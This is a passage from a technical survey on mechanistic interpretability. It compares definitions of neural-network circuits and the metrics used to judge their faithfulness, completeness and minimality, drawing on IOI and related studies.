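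**An attribution graph for one prompt** meets Rai and colleagues' broad criterion of a pathway between features, and Barez and colleagues explicitly include circuits for single prompts. It is less clear whether the graph meets the other feature-based definitions. Its edges depend on the prompt as well as the weights, and its features belong to the replacement model, so whether it is a subgraph "of the network" depends on how loosely one reads that phrase.

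A single prompt is not a task or a dataset, so Sharkey and colleagues' procedure doesn't cover the graph. Yet their criticism of circuits for whole tasks is a reason to study single prompts. They cite Miller and colleagues' finding that a circuit can match a model's average performance while poorly approximating its behaviour on individual prompts. The Northeastern course has exercises using both EAP-IG and Anthropic's tool for making attribution graphs, although the graphs from Anthropic's tool don't meet the course's own definition of a circuit.

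### For and against a loose definition

The looser definitions can be defended because the concepts they rely on are not settled. Bereska and Gavves call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers do not yet share a basic framework. They define a feature as a unit that can't be broken down, but they also suggest that features are what a network would assign to single neurons if it had enough neurons. Until researchers know which definition is right, they can't define a circuit precisely in terms of features.

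A strict definition could also have excluded useful research. If Rai and colleagues had kept to features joined by weights, their guide for beginners would have left out the most studied circuit in a language model. A definition limited to heads and MLP layers would have excluded attribution graphs. Olah and colleagues wrote *Zoom In* about image models and could not have known which units would prove useful in transformers.

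A definition of a circuit can leave the choice of nodes open and still be specific about the rest. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the computational graph underlying a model's behaviour on a specific task or dataset. It treats neurons and autoencoder features as alternative units for the graph. Researchers can compare a circuit made of neurons with one made of features, because both are sparse subgraphs for the same task. They still have to decide how sparse the subgraph must be, but the definition makes it clear that this decision is needed.

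Leaving open whether anyone has to understand the circuit is harder to defend. Suppose a researcher writes that a model "has a circuit" for refusing dangerous requests. Under Ferrando and colleagues' definition, this means that some of the model's components work together to produce refusals, which would be true of almost any model that refuses reliably. Under Nanda's intuitive definition, it also means that people can follow how those components produce refusals, which is a much stronger claim and needs different evidence. Researchers can specify which definition they mean even though the field is immature.

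The definition also affects broader claims, such as universality, the hypothesis that the same circuits form in different models. If every QK matrix is a circuit, all transformers trivially share QK circuits. If a circuit is an unlabelled list of heads, the hypothesis is hard even to state, because head 9.6 in one model doesn't correspond to head 9.6 in another. Researchers can compare induction circuits across models only because they know what the two kinds of head in these circuits do.

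Bereska and Gavves distinguish a strong version of the universality hypothesis, in which the same circuits appear in every model, from a weak version, in which models reach similar solutions through circuits that may differ. They report evidence for the weak version but not the strong one. Which version a result supports depends on how much detail the definition of a circuit includes. For example, two models might both detect a repeated name and then copy a different name, but use different numbers of heads in different layers. Their circuits are the same if a circuit is defined as those two steps, but different if it is defined as a particular set of heads and edges.

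Method names can cause similar confusion. Naseem calls the ACDC algorithm "edge pruning", but Edge Pruning is a quite different method by Bhaskar and colleagues. A reader who confuses the two might expect ACDC to account for interactions it can miss.

A forum thread titled *What is a circuit?* shows how hard it can be to get a clear answer. The poster asks how crisp circuits are and which examples from real models are robust. One commenter recommends the ACDC paper, adding that circuits are "generally, not crisp", and suggests the ARENA curriculum for robust examples. This is reasonable advice, but the ACDC algorithm returns edges without labels, while ARENA teaches circuits through the labelled IOI heads. The poster would still have to work out that these are different kinds of result, and might not learn about weight-level circuits at all.

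Authors could avoid much of this confusion without agreeing on one definition. They could call a subgraph a candidate circuit until they have tested it, as the Northeastern exercise does, and specify its nodes, its edges and the prompts it covers. They could also say whether they have explained the relevant parts or only located them, a distinction that Rai and colleagues and Sharkey and colleagues make.

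## Faithfulness and the ways it is measured

Researchers usually test a candidate circuit by replacing activations in the rest of the model and checking whether the behaviour persists. If it does, they call the circuit faithful. But they differ on how to compare the circuit with the model, which activations to replace, and how to average over prompts. The same circuit can get a nearly perfect score on one test and a negative score on another.

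### Gaps, ratios and baselines

For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced every attention head outside the circuit with its mean activation and measured the average logit difference. They write this as $F(C)$ for a circuit $C$ and $F(M)$ for the whole model, and measure faithfulness as

$$|F(M) - F(C)|.$$

The model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's score. The IOI paper reports this gap as 0.46, though other sources may quote it as 0.2.

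Despite the name "faithfulness", a lower number is better on this measure. Wang and colleagues also report a score of 0.1 for a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which has no negative or backup name movers. That is a good score here, though it would be very poor as a ratio, and they call it comparable to the full circuit's. Because this test alone gives no reason to prefer 26 heads to 13, they also tested completeness and minimality.

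A gap is hard to compare across models, because 0.46 is small next to a logit difference of 10 and large next to a logit difference of 1. Miller and colleagues use the ratio $F(C)/F(M)$ instead, written as a percentage. A ratio can still give a circuit credit for something it didn't do. If the model slightly prefers "Mary" even without the relevant information, a circuit with nothing in it will get a score above zero. Many later studies therefore subtract a baseline $b$:

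$$\frac{F(C) - b}{F(M) - b}.$$

The baseline can be the score when everything is ablated, or the full model's score on an altered prompt. These scores are equal if the ablation uses values from that altered prompt, but not if it uses zeros.

Suppose the model has a logit difference of 4.0, the circuit 3.1 and the baseline 1.0. If the model chooses only between "Mary" and "John", one can also calculate the KL divergence and the accuracy:

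| Measure | Calculation for the circuit | Circuit | Empty circuit | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 4.0 − 3.1 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Ratio | 3.1 / 4.0 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Normalised score | (3.1 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) | 0.70 | 0 | 1 |
| KL divergence | "Mary" has a probability of 98.2 percent in the model and 95.7 percent in the circuit | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Accuracy | "Mary" has the higher logit | 100% | 100% | 100% |

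Accuracy is no use here, because even the empty circuit picks the right name. It only registers errors large enough to change the answer.

In a real model, KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it penalises a circuit that ranks the two names correctly but no longer predicts a name at all. The logit difference would not detect that failure. KL divergence can also become infinite because of rounding. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found this in Pythia-160M, a small language model, where some tokens' probabilities were rounded to exactly zero.

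The normalised score depends on the altered prompt. With three unrelated names, the baseline might be 0, and the circuit in the table would score 0.78. If the altered prompt swapped the two names, the baseline would be about −4.0 and the score would be 7.1/8.0, or 0.89. A different altered prompt would usually change the circuit's 3.1 as well. A normalised score of 0.89 therefore isn't necessarily better than one of 0.70 from another study.

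### Averaging over prompts

Suppose the model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, the circuit scores 4 and 1.5, and the baseline is zero. Write $m_n$ and $c_n$ for the model's and the circuit's scores on prompt $n$. One way to measure the error is to add up the scores before dividing:

$$\left|1 - \frac{\sum_n c_n}{\sum_n m_n}\right| = \left|1 - \frac{5.5}{4.5}\right| = 0.22.$$

Another is to work out the error on each prompt and then average over the $N$ prompts:

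$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \left|1 - \frac{c_n}{m_n}\right| = \frac{0 + 2}{2} = 1.0.$$

The second prompt dominates the per-prompt average because the model's score on it is so small. The circuit's score on that prompt is only 1 too high, but this error is twice the model's score.

Wu and colleagues recommend summing over prompts before dividing. They studied subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the model has to choose a verb form that matches a singular or plural noun. Even when they found a separate circuit for each prompt, the error varied widely between prompts and reached about 20 on one. The largest errors tended to occur where the model barely preferred the right verb form. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended instead to be larger where the model's preference was stronger. They conclude that the extreme scores mostly come from dividing by a number close to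 zero.

They also point out that methods such as EAP-IG, by averaging edge scores over prompts, look for a circuit that accounts for the model's total behaviour, so it makes sense to judge the circuit on that total.

However, errors on individual prompts can cancel out when the scores are summed. If the model scores 4 on each of two prompts and the circuit scores 7 and 1, the ratio of the sums is 1, although the circuit is off by 3 each time. The gap that Wang and colleagues used has the same weakness, because they averaged before taking the absolute value.

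Miller and colleagues found signs that this matters for the IOI circuit. The middle half of its scores on individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Small denominators can explain the outliers, but they explain the spread among typical prompts less convincingly, since GPT-2 small has a large logit difference on most IOI prompts. Miller and colleagues suggest reporting the worst case as well as the average.

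Averaging the absolute gaps and dividing by the model's average score would avoid both problems. This gives 0.22 in the first example and 0.75 in the second. KL divergence also keeps errors from cancelling, because it is never negative.

### Nodes, edges and replacement values

Miller and colleagues tested the IOI circuit again while varying one part of the method at a time:

| Change to the test | Effect on the percentage recovered |
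|---|---|
| Patch the edges outside the circuit instead of the heads | Higher |
| Take replacement values from one altered prompt instead of a mean | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for heads |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than with the repeated name second |
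| Divide for each prompt before averaging | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100 percent and others below zero. Miller and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues would have been much less confident in their circuit, and might have chosen different edges, if they had seen such scores. Circuits for completing Python documentation and for recalling which sport an athlete plays were similarly sensitive.

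Patching edges instead of heads matters most for the original study's claim, because its test kept connections that its diagram leaves out. The published score of 87 percent therefore comes from a test that doesn't quite match the hypothesis. Miller and colleagues think a circuit specified by edges should be tested by patching edges. When they did this at the specified token positions, the median score was well over 100 percent, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.

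Knocking out nodes is effectively the same as the source-level test described earlier, which keeps all of a node's outgoing edges if any of them is in the circuit.

Such a test can be impossible to fail. Take the nine-edge graph from the first section, where the model's logit difference is 3.5, and suppose someone proposes a circuit with six edges: E→A, E→B, E→M, A→O, B→M and M→O. This leaves out E→O, A→M and B→O. If B contributes nothing on the altered prompt, the two tests give:

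| Test | Edges kept | A, directly | B, directly | M | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-level | 6 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 63% |
| Source-level | 9 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 100% |

In the edge-level test, M contributes only 0.2 because it no longer receives A's normal output. In the source-level test, E, A, B and M each have an outgoing edge in the circuit, so the test keeps all nine edges and runs the whole model. Its 100 percent score therefore does not measure whether the six edges are the right ones.

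Keeping more edges raised the score for Bayat Makou and colleagues, but the IOI circuit scored higher when Miller and colleagues kept fewer edges. One possible reason is that the published diagram has no connection from the name movers to the negative name movers. McDougall and colleagues showed that the negative name movers respond to what the name movers copy, so cutting that connection should make the negative name movers suppress "Mary" less.

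The direction of patching also matters. Miller and colleagues point out that inserting normal values into the circuit's nodes during a run on the altered prompt also sends those values along edges outside the circuit. The Python docstring circuit was tested this way.

The replacement values can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues use this to explain ACDC's poor results with altered inputs on the two tiny transformers with known circuits. One of these models outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges, from the input to an attention head, matters only because it carries each token's position to the head.

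Positions are the same in every input, so replacing this edge's value with one from another input changes nothing that the model uses. Replacing it with zero removes the position information and breaks the model. The edge is therefore necessary under zero ablation but not under resampling. The ACDC study counted edges as correct if they were necessary under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead counted those necessary under resampling, ACDC and two other methods, adapted to work on edges, recovered the circuits perfectly.

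The same applies to IOI. A researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever tells GPT-2 that a name comes next should use zero ablation. Mean ablation over sentences with three names keeps that information in place, so it tests only how the model chooses between names. Both are reasonable things to study, and "the IOI task" could refer to either.

### Patching the rest or setting it to zero

The effect is large in newer models too. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that reports two scores for each circuit. Both use the normalised formula, with the full model's score on an altered prompt as the baseline. In the first, the patched score, edges outside the circuit carry values from the altered prompt. The second measures what the circuit can do alone, and in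 these experiments the team computed it by setting every component outside the circuit to zero.

A circuit for the IOI task in Llama-3.2-1B, found with EAP-IG, scored 1.00 when patched but only 0.35 when only the circuit was kept. A circuit of single neurons and attention channels, found with the same method, scored 1.00 and 0.24 on the same two measures.

Neither circuit was small. The first contained 371 of the model's 528 heads and MLP layers, or 70 percent. A perfect patched score is less impressive for a circuit that size, yet setting the other 30 percent to zero removed almost two thirds of the behaviour.

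This could mean that the circuit lacks something the task requires, or that the components left out of it supply values that are the same on both prompts, such as a constant that later layers depend on. Patching leaves these values in place, while zero ablation removes them. The two scores can't distinguish these explanations, but mean ablation, which CircuitKIT also offers, could help because it would keep the constants.

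On GPT-2 small, the choice of score also changed how the search methods compared on the IOI task:

| Search method | Patched | Kept alone |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| EAP-GP, which averages gradients along a different path | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| CD-T, which tracks relevant parts of activations without using gradients | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The first three methods are indistinguishable on the patched score. CD-T comes last on that score but first when only the circuit is kept. Of CD-T's 15 highest-ranked components, 12 were MLP layers, and the other three were not among the IOI heads that Seth and colleagues used for comparison.

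A normalised score can also be negative. When plain EAP selected neurons and attention channels in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit scored 0.89 when patched and −0.35 when kept alone. In the second case, its logit difference was −0.57, compared with 1.69 for the full model, so the wrong name got a higher logit than the right one. The score can fall below zero because the baseline comes from an intact model on an altered prompt, and a model with many components set to zero can do worse than that.

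Some studies limit scores to between 0 and 1, which would hide such reversals. This matters more in an example from Seth and colleagues, who looked for a circuit that makes Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct refuse harmful requests. The circuit recovered 85 percent of the difference between harmful and harmless requests when patched, but scored −2.61 when kept alone. On their measure of refusal, the reduced model was further toward compliance on harmful requests than the full model was on harmless ones. If the score had been limited to 0, readers would have concluded only that the circuit failed to produce refusals.

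A high patched score also did not mean that a ranking of components was useful for other purposes. The team used ten ranking methods to decide which 30 percent of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to remove. Rankings with higher patched scores tended to leave a less accurate model (rank correlation −0.78). This result comes from one model, one set of yes-or-no questions and one random seed. In a separate experiment on storing parts of a model at lower precision, the score for circuits kept alone predicted how much accuracy remained, but the patched score did not.

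### Performing well or behaving like the model

A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers may prefer "Mary" more strongly than GPT-2 does. Whether this makes it better or worse depends on what the researcher wants to know. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that researchers use "faithfulness" both for whether a circuit helps the model perform well and for whether it captures everything that affects performance, including parts that reduce it. Some studies search for one kind of circuit and then evaluate it with a measure suited to the other.

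The benchmark therefore has two measures. Both start from the normalised score $f$, with the fully ablated model as the baseline, and apply it to circuits of different sizes. If $C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds with a proportion $k$ of the model's edges, then

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk.$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the average score over all circuit sizes, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the average distance from the model's own score of 1, so the best value is 0. In practice, the researchers evaluate ten sizes between 0.1 and 100 percent of the edges and draw straight lines between the results.

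If a method's circuits score 1.5 at half of all sizes and 0.5 at the other half, its CPR is 1.0, the same as for circuits that match the model exactly, but its CMD is 0.5 instead of 0. If the circuits score 1.5 at every size, CPR improves to 1.5 while CMD stays at 0.5.

For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, some of the results were:

| Search method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
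| Random edges | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Learned masks | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Patching every edge in turn | 2.30 | 0.02 |

The mask method, uniform gradient sampling, trains its masks to preserve the model's predictions. Its circuits perform about as well as the model but no better, so it does poorly on CPR compared with EAP-IG, even though the two methods have the same CMD.

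Mueller and colleagues build different circuits for CPR and CMD, which is why the last row can combine an average score of 2.30 with a CMD of 0.02. If both numbers came from the same circuits, the average distance from 1 would be at least 1.30. For CPR, they keep the edges with the highest scores, which help the model give the right answer. For CMD, they keep the edges with the largest absolute scores, whether these help or hurt. The two numbers in a row therefore describe a search method, not any single circuit.

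This distinction also helps in reading older results. The gap that Wang and colleagues used penalises a circuit for doing better than the model, as CMD does. When a result is given as a percentage of the logit difference recovered, readers can easily take higher to be better, as with CPR, though Miller and colleagues were concerned when the IOI circuit scored above 100 percent.

Averaging over sizes lets researchers compare methods without first choosing a cutoff, but it gives little weight to the small circuits that people are most likely to study. Circuits with up to 1 percent of the edges account for 1 percent of the weight in each integral, while those with more than half the edges account for half. The circuit that ACDC found for comparing numbers has 68 of about 32,000 edges, which is well under 1 percent. Random edges would get their CPR of 0.25 if the circuits recovered nothing with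 up to 50 percent of the edges, because the area under the straight line from there to the full model is 0.25.

### Faithful circuits and faithful scores

All of these measures compare a circuit's behaviour with the model's, but some texts also use "faithfulness" in other senses. Barez and colleagues write in their survey that researchers often consider a circuit faithful if it is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. The tests above cover only sufficiency, so a circuit could pass all of them even if the model still performed the task with the circuit removed.

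A few pages later, the survey proposes a standard set of evaluations, in which "attribution faithfulness" means something else: whether the importance scores that a method assigns to components match the effects of actually intervening on them. If $a(S, x)$ is the score for components $S$ on prompt $x$, and $s(S, x)$ is the measured effect of ablating them, one can calculate the correlation between the two or the average error

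$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,|a(S, x) - s(S, x)|\,\big].$$

In this scheme, the ratio of the circuit's performance to the model's is called "sufficiency" and comes under "causal validity". The categories overlap, though. One measure listed under attribution faithfulness is how much of the difference in behaviour between two prompts is recovered by patching a set of components from one into the other. That is a normalised score for the components, and it doesn't use the importance scores.

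Accurate importance scores don't guarantee a faithful circuit. When either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, the accurate score for each is zero, so a circuit built from the highest-scoring components would leave out both and fail. A method with inaccurate scores can still find good circuits, as EAP did for Syed and colleagues.

In a similar case from the benchmark results, exact patching did worse than EAP-IG on the IOI task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, with a CMD of 0.49 compared with 0.02. Exact patching measures each edge's effect by patching every edge in turn, while EAP-IG only estimates it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done worse partly because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer prompts. They also note that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together, which is what a test of the whole circuit measures.

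## Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can leave out parts that the model uses, if other parts do the same job. It can also contain parts that do nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the IOI circuit for completeness and minimality as well. An invented model in which only two heads matter shows what these tests measure. The logit difference is 3 with head A alone, head B alone, or both, and 0 with neither.

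The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful because it scores 3, the same as the model. But removing A would not make the model fail, because B would still produce the answer.

### The tests in the IOI study

To be complete, a circuit $C$ has to keep behaving like the model $M$ when the same heads are missing from both. For every subset $K$ of $C$, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

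should be small. Here $F$ is the average logit difference, as before, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the heads in $K$. If $K$ is empty, the formula gives the faithfulness gap, so a complete circuit is always faithful. In the two-head model, the scores are:

| Circuit | Heads removed from both | Circuit's score | Model's score | Incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
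| {A} | A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| {A, B} | None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| {A, B} | A or B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| {A, B} | A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So {A} is incomplete and {A, B} is complete.

For minimality, every head $v$ in the circuit has to matter in at least one situation. There must be some subset $K$ of the circuit, not containing $v$, for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Take head A in the circuit {A, B}. If $K$ is empty, removing A changes nothing, because B still gives 3. If $K$ = {B}, removing A lowers the score from 3 to 0. One such $K$ is enough, so A passes, and so does B for the same reason. Yet either head could be dropped from {A, B} without any loss, so the circuit isn't minimal in the ordinary sense. The IOI test excludes only heads that make no difference whatever else is missing.

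Completeness is harder to establish than minimality because it must hold for every subset $K$ of the circuit, while minimality requires only one suitable $K$ for each head. A single bad subset proves a circuit incomplete, but proving it complete would mean checking all of its subsets, about 67 million for 26 heads.

Wang and colleagues looked for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the model differently. When they removed random sets or whole classes, such as all the name movers, the circuit and the model kept similar scores. When they built sets one head at a time to maximize the incompleteness score, it reached as high as 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference. One of these sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The others also mixed several classes, so the researchers could not tell what the circuit was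 missing.

The worst case may be higher than 3.09, because the search considered only ten randomly chosen heads at each step. The paper's pseudocode also picks the head that most changes the circuit's own score, not the one that most increases the difference between circuit and model.

The simpler circuit of 13 heads did worse on the easier tests, in which the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. After these removals, the model often did much better than this circuit, as one would expect if the circuit lacked the backup heads. But the step-by-step search found similarly high incompleteness scores for both circuits. Adding the other 13 heads therefore made the circuit more complete, but not fully so.

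On minimality, all 26 heads passed, in the sense that removing each one changed the score by at least 1 percent of the model's logit difference for some $K$. The results varied a great deal:

| Head tested | Heads already removed | Score before | Score after | Change, as a share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (duplicate-token) | The other two duplicate-token heads | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 8.10 (S-inhibition) | The other three S-inhibition heads | 1.01 | 0.24 | 22% |
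| 9.6 (name mover) | The other two name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 9.0 (backup name mover) | All other name-moving and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

Head 9.6 passed even though removing it raised the score, because the formula measures only the size of the change, not its direction. Head 9.0 passed with a change of 0.04, measured in a circuit that had already lost most of its ability. The definition doesn't specify how large a change has to be.

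### Removing the circuit

Many later studies replaced the search over subsets with a single experiment. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) argue that the original test is intractable and that sampling a few subsets is unreliable. They remove the whole circuit and measure how accurately the rest of the model does the task. If the circuit was complete, the rest should do no better than chance.

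This is close to the original test with $K$ equal to the whole circuit, just as faithfulness is the original test with $K$ empty. It leads to the same conclusions in the two-head model, where removing {A} leaves a score of 3 and removing {A, B} leaves 0.

The two tests give different results if the model needs both heads. Suppose A and B each score 0 alone but score 3 together. Removing A then destroys the behaviour, so the circuit {A} passes the removal test even though it leaves out B and can't do the task. It would fail the original test, which includes the case where $K$ is empty. Under the new definition, a complete circuit therefore no longer has to be faithful.

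Yu and colleagues report such a result for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where they used ACDC to find a circuit with 2.45 percent of the edges. The circuit alone chose the right name 51.6 percent of the time, and the rest of the model did so 50.6 percent. By the removal test the circuit was almost perfectly complete, but its own performance was close to chance. They set removed edges to zero, which may account for some of the lost accuracy.

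The removal test can also miss spare parts that matter only in combination. Suppose a third model needs any two of the heads A, B and D. The circuit {A, B} scores 3, and removing it from the model leaves only D, which scores 0, so the circuit passes both the faithfulness test and the removal test. But if A is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works using B and D. The original test with $K$ = {A} would detect this difference.

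Removal tests have a more basic problem, because removing almost anything important will damage a task. Wang and colleagues found that knocking out only GPT-2 small's first MLP layer made the average logit difference negative. That layer alone would therefore pass a removal test for IOI, although nobody would call it a complete account of how the model finds the name.

Yu and colleagues avoid some of these problems by searching for circuits that pass several tests at once. Their method, DiscoGP, trains masks on weights and edges with a loss that favors accuracy when only the circuit is present, chance performance when it is absent, and a small circuit. For IOI, this gave a circuit with 2.03 percent of the edges and 1.79 percent of the weights. The circuit alone was right 100 percent of the time, and the rest of the model was right 49.2 percent of the time.

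Lower accuracy after removing a circuit isn't always better. On a task where GPT-2 chooses between words such as "themselves" and "herself", removing a circuit that DiscoGP found by masking only edges left an accuracy of 21 percent, so the remaining network mostly chose the wrong word. That accuracy is further from chance than the 54.6 percent left after removing ACDC's circuit.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

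The model that needs either head is an example of an OR gate, and the model that needs both is an example of an AND gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses these gates, and a third called an ADDER, to explain which edges each test requires. A gate consists of a node and the edges that enter it. In an ADDER, each edge contributes separately, so removing one reduces the node's effect without eliminating it.

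Chen and colleagues also define completeness by removing the circuit. They show that the smallest circuits to pass the two tests are then different:

| Edges entering the node | Smallest faithful circuit | Smallest complete circuit |
|---|---|---|
| AND | All of them | Any one |
| OR | Any one | All of them |
| ADDER | All of them | All of them |

For example, suppose a model has a two-input AND gate and a two-input OR gate, and an ADDER combines their outputs, which makes six edges in total. A circuit can leave out one OR edge and still be faithful, or leave out one AND edge and still be complete, but it must include all six edges to be both faithful and complete.

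The direction of patching determines which edges a search finds. Noising detects every AND edge but can miss OR edges, because another input keeps the gate on. Denoising does the reverse. Most search methods use noising, so the circuits they find can be faithful and still lack OR edges.

Chen and colleagues address this by combining noising and denoising searches. They label an edge AND if only the noising search finds it, OR if only the denoising search finds it, and ADDER if both do. They tested this on three tasks in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. For the same number of edges, removing a circuit found by the combined search did more damage than removing one found by noising alone. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, so a faithfulness test would not identify the more complete one.

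To check the labels, the researchers removed one or two edges from the same node. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but this partly follows from how the edges were labeled, since noising would otherwise have found the edge. The functions of the connected heads were more informative. In the IOI circuit, the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function, while the inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. This fits the idea that OR gates join interchangeable parts and AND gates join steps that are all necessary.

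The labels also depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising search keeps many more than the denoising search, some ADDER edges will look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the same number of edges in both searches, which they found worked acceptably. The proportions of the gates also varied with the search method. ACDC found similar numbers of all three, while mask training found mostly ADDER edges. Some nodes, such as one that needs any two of its three inputs, may not fit any of the labels.

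### Completeness in newer studies

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, give an example of the same asymmetry in a trained language model. They built a small model of children's stories in which only eight neurons per MLP layer can be active at once, so that single neurons are easier to interpret. For each of 16 prompts they looked for neurons that support the model's next word, and calculated

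$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{P_{\text{circuit}}}{P_{\text{full}}}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{P_{\text{ablated}}}{P_{\text{full}}}.$$

$P_{\text{full}}$ is the probability the intact model gives to the word, $P_{\text{circuit}}$ is the probability with all other neurons set to zero, and $P_{\text{ablated}}$ is the probability with only the circuit's neurons set to zero. A good completeness score is therefore close to 0, although the name suggests that higher would be better.

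The table shows the smallest circuit that met each target, within a limit of 50 neurons:

| Next word | Neurons needed to keep 95% of the probability | Neurons to remove to leave at most 20% |
|---|---|---|
| "mirror" | 3 | Not reached |
| "treasure" | 12 | 37 |
| "eat" | 11 | 11 |
| "table" | 19 | 4 |
| "cry" | 15 | 3 |

After "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons alone were enough for the model to predict "mirror" with 96 percent of the original probability. When those three were removed, the model still predicted it with 90.5 percent of the original probability. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that redundant pathways support the same word, as in an OR gate. The prediction of "cry" is more like an AND gate, because removing three neurons was enough to prevent it, but fifteen were needed to preserve it.

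However, probabilities understate the importance of the "mirror" circuit. The model originally gave the word a probability of 99.9 percent, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. Ablating the three neurons reduced the odds to about 9 to 1, but the probability only fell to about 90 percent because it had started so close to 100.

Barez and colleagues use "completeness" more broadly, for how much of a behaviour the identified components account for. One of their measures is the share of the loss recovered,

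$$\frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}},$$

where $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss after ablation and $L_{\text{reconstructed}}$ is the loss when a reconstruction replaces the original activations. They designed it for tools such as sparse autoencoders but also recommend loss or behaviour recovery for circuits. Applied to a circuit, it is essentially the normalised faithfulness score from the previous section. Another of their measures, behavioural coverage, is the share of prompts on which ablating the components changes the result by more than a chosen amount.

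These two measures can give opposite answers. The circuit {A} in the OR model recovers everything, so its recovery is 1. But ablating A changes nothing on any prompt, so its coverage is 0. The following table applies all these measures to the two-head models, using logit differences for every row:

| Measure of completeness | {A} in the OR model | {A, B} in the OR model | {A} in the AND model |
|---|---|---|---|
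| Worst subset (Wang and colleagues) | 3, incomplete | 0, complete | 3, incomplete |
| Share left after removal (as in Korznikov and colleagues) | 1, incomplete | 0, complete | 0, complete |
| Behaviour recovered (Barez and colleagues) | 1, complete | 1, complete | 0, incomplete |
| Behavioural coverage (Barez and colleagues) | 0, incomplete | 1, complete | 1, complete |

In their survey, Barez and colleagues classify the removal test under causal validity, not completeness. Their necessity score is one minus the share of performance that remains after removal. They would therefore describe a circuit as necessary where Yu and colleagues call it complete.

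### Minimality as size

The meaning of minimality also changed. Yu and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, treat it as sparsity, usually the share of the model's edges that a circuit contains. Sparsity is easy to calculate and to use in a search, but it only ranks circuits by size and doesn't identify unnecessary parts of a particular circuit.

The ranking also depends on whether one counts weights, edges or nodes. Yu and colleagues compared DiscoGP with a method that prunes only weights. On the IOI task, the weight-pruning method kept 1.87 percent of the weights, about as few as DiscoGP, but it kept all of the edges and 93.6 percent of the nodes.

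A circuit with few parts may not have a simple explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes counting the parts of an explanation from measuring the length of its description or of the shortest program that generates it. These measures may rank explanations differently. For example, a circuit of two heads that each do several things could take longer to explain than a circuit of ten neurons that each do one thing.

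Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, return to the question of whether a circuit contains anything it doesn't need. They define four kinds of minimal circuit, from weakest to strongest. Each requires the circuit to pass a faithfulness test that the researcher has chosen in advance:

| Kind of minimality | Condition | {A, B} in the OR model | {A} in the OR model |
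|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component makes the circuit fail | No | Yes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component makes it fail | No | Yes |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components makes it fail | No | Yes |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit passes | No | Yes |

If the test is whether the circuit scores 3, {A, B} fails even the weakest condition for minimality, because it still scores 3 after either head is removed. Yet it passes the IOI minimality test. If the test also requires the model to fail once the circuit is removed, {A} fails and {A, B} is the smallest circuit that passes. Readers therefore learn little from the claim that a circuit is minimal unless the test is named.

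Local and subset minimality differ when parts cancel each other out. Hadad and colleagues use a toy network that combines its parts with XOR, an operation in which two copies of the same value cancel. One part gives the right answer on its own, and two others both output $x_1$. Removing any single part from a circuit of these three gives a wrong answer, but removing both copies of $x_1$ keeps the answer correct.

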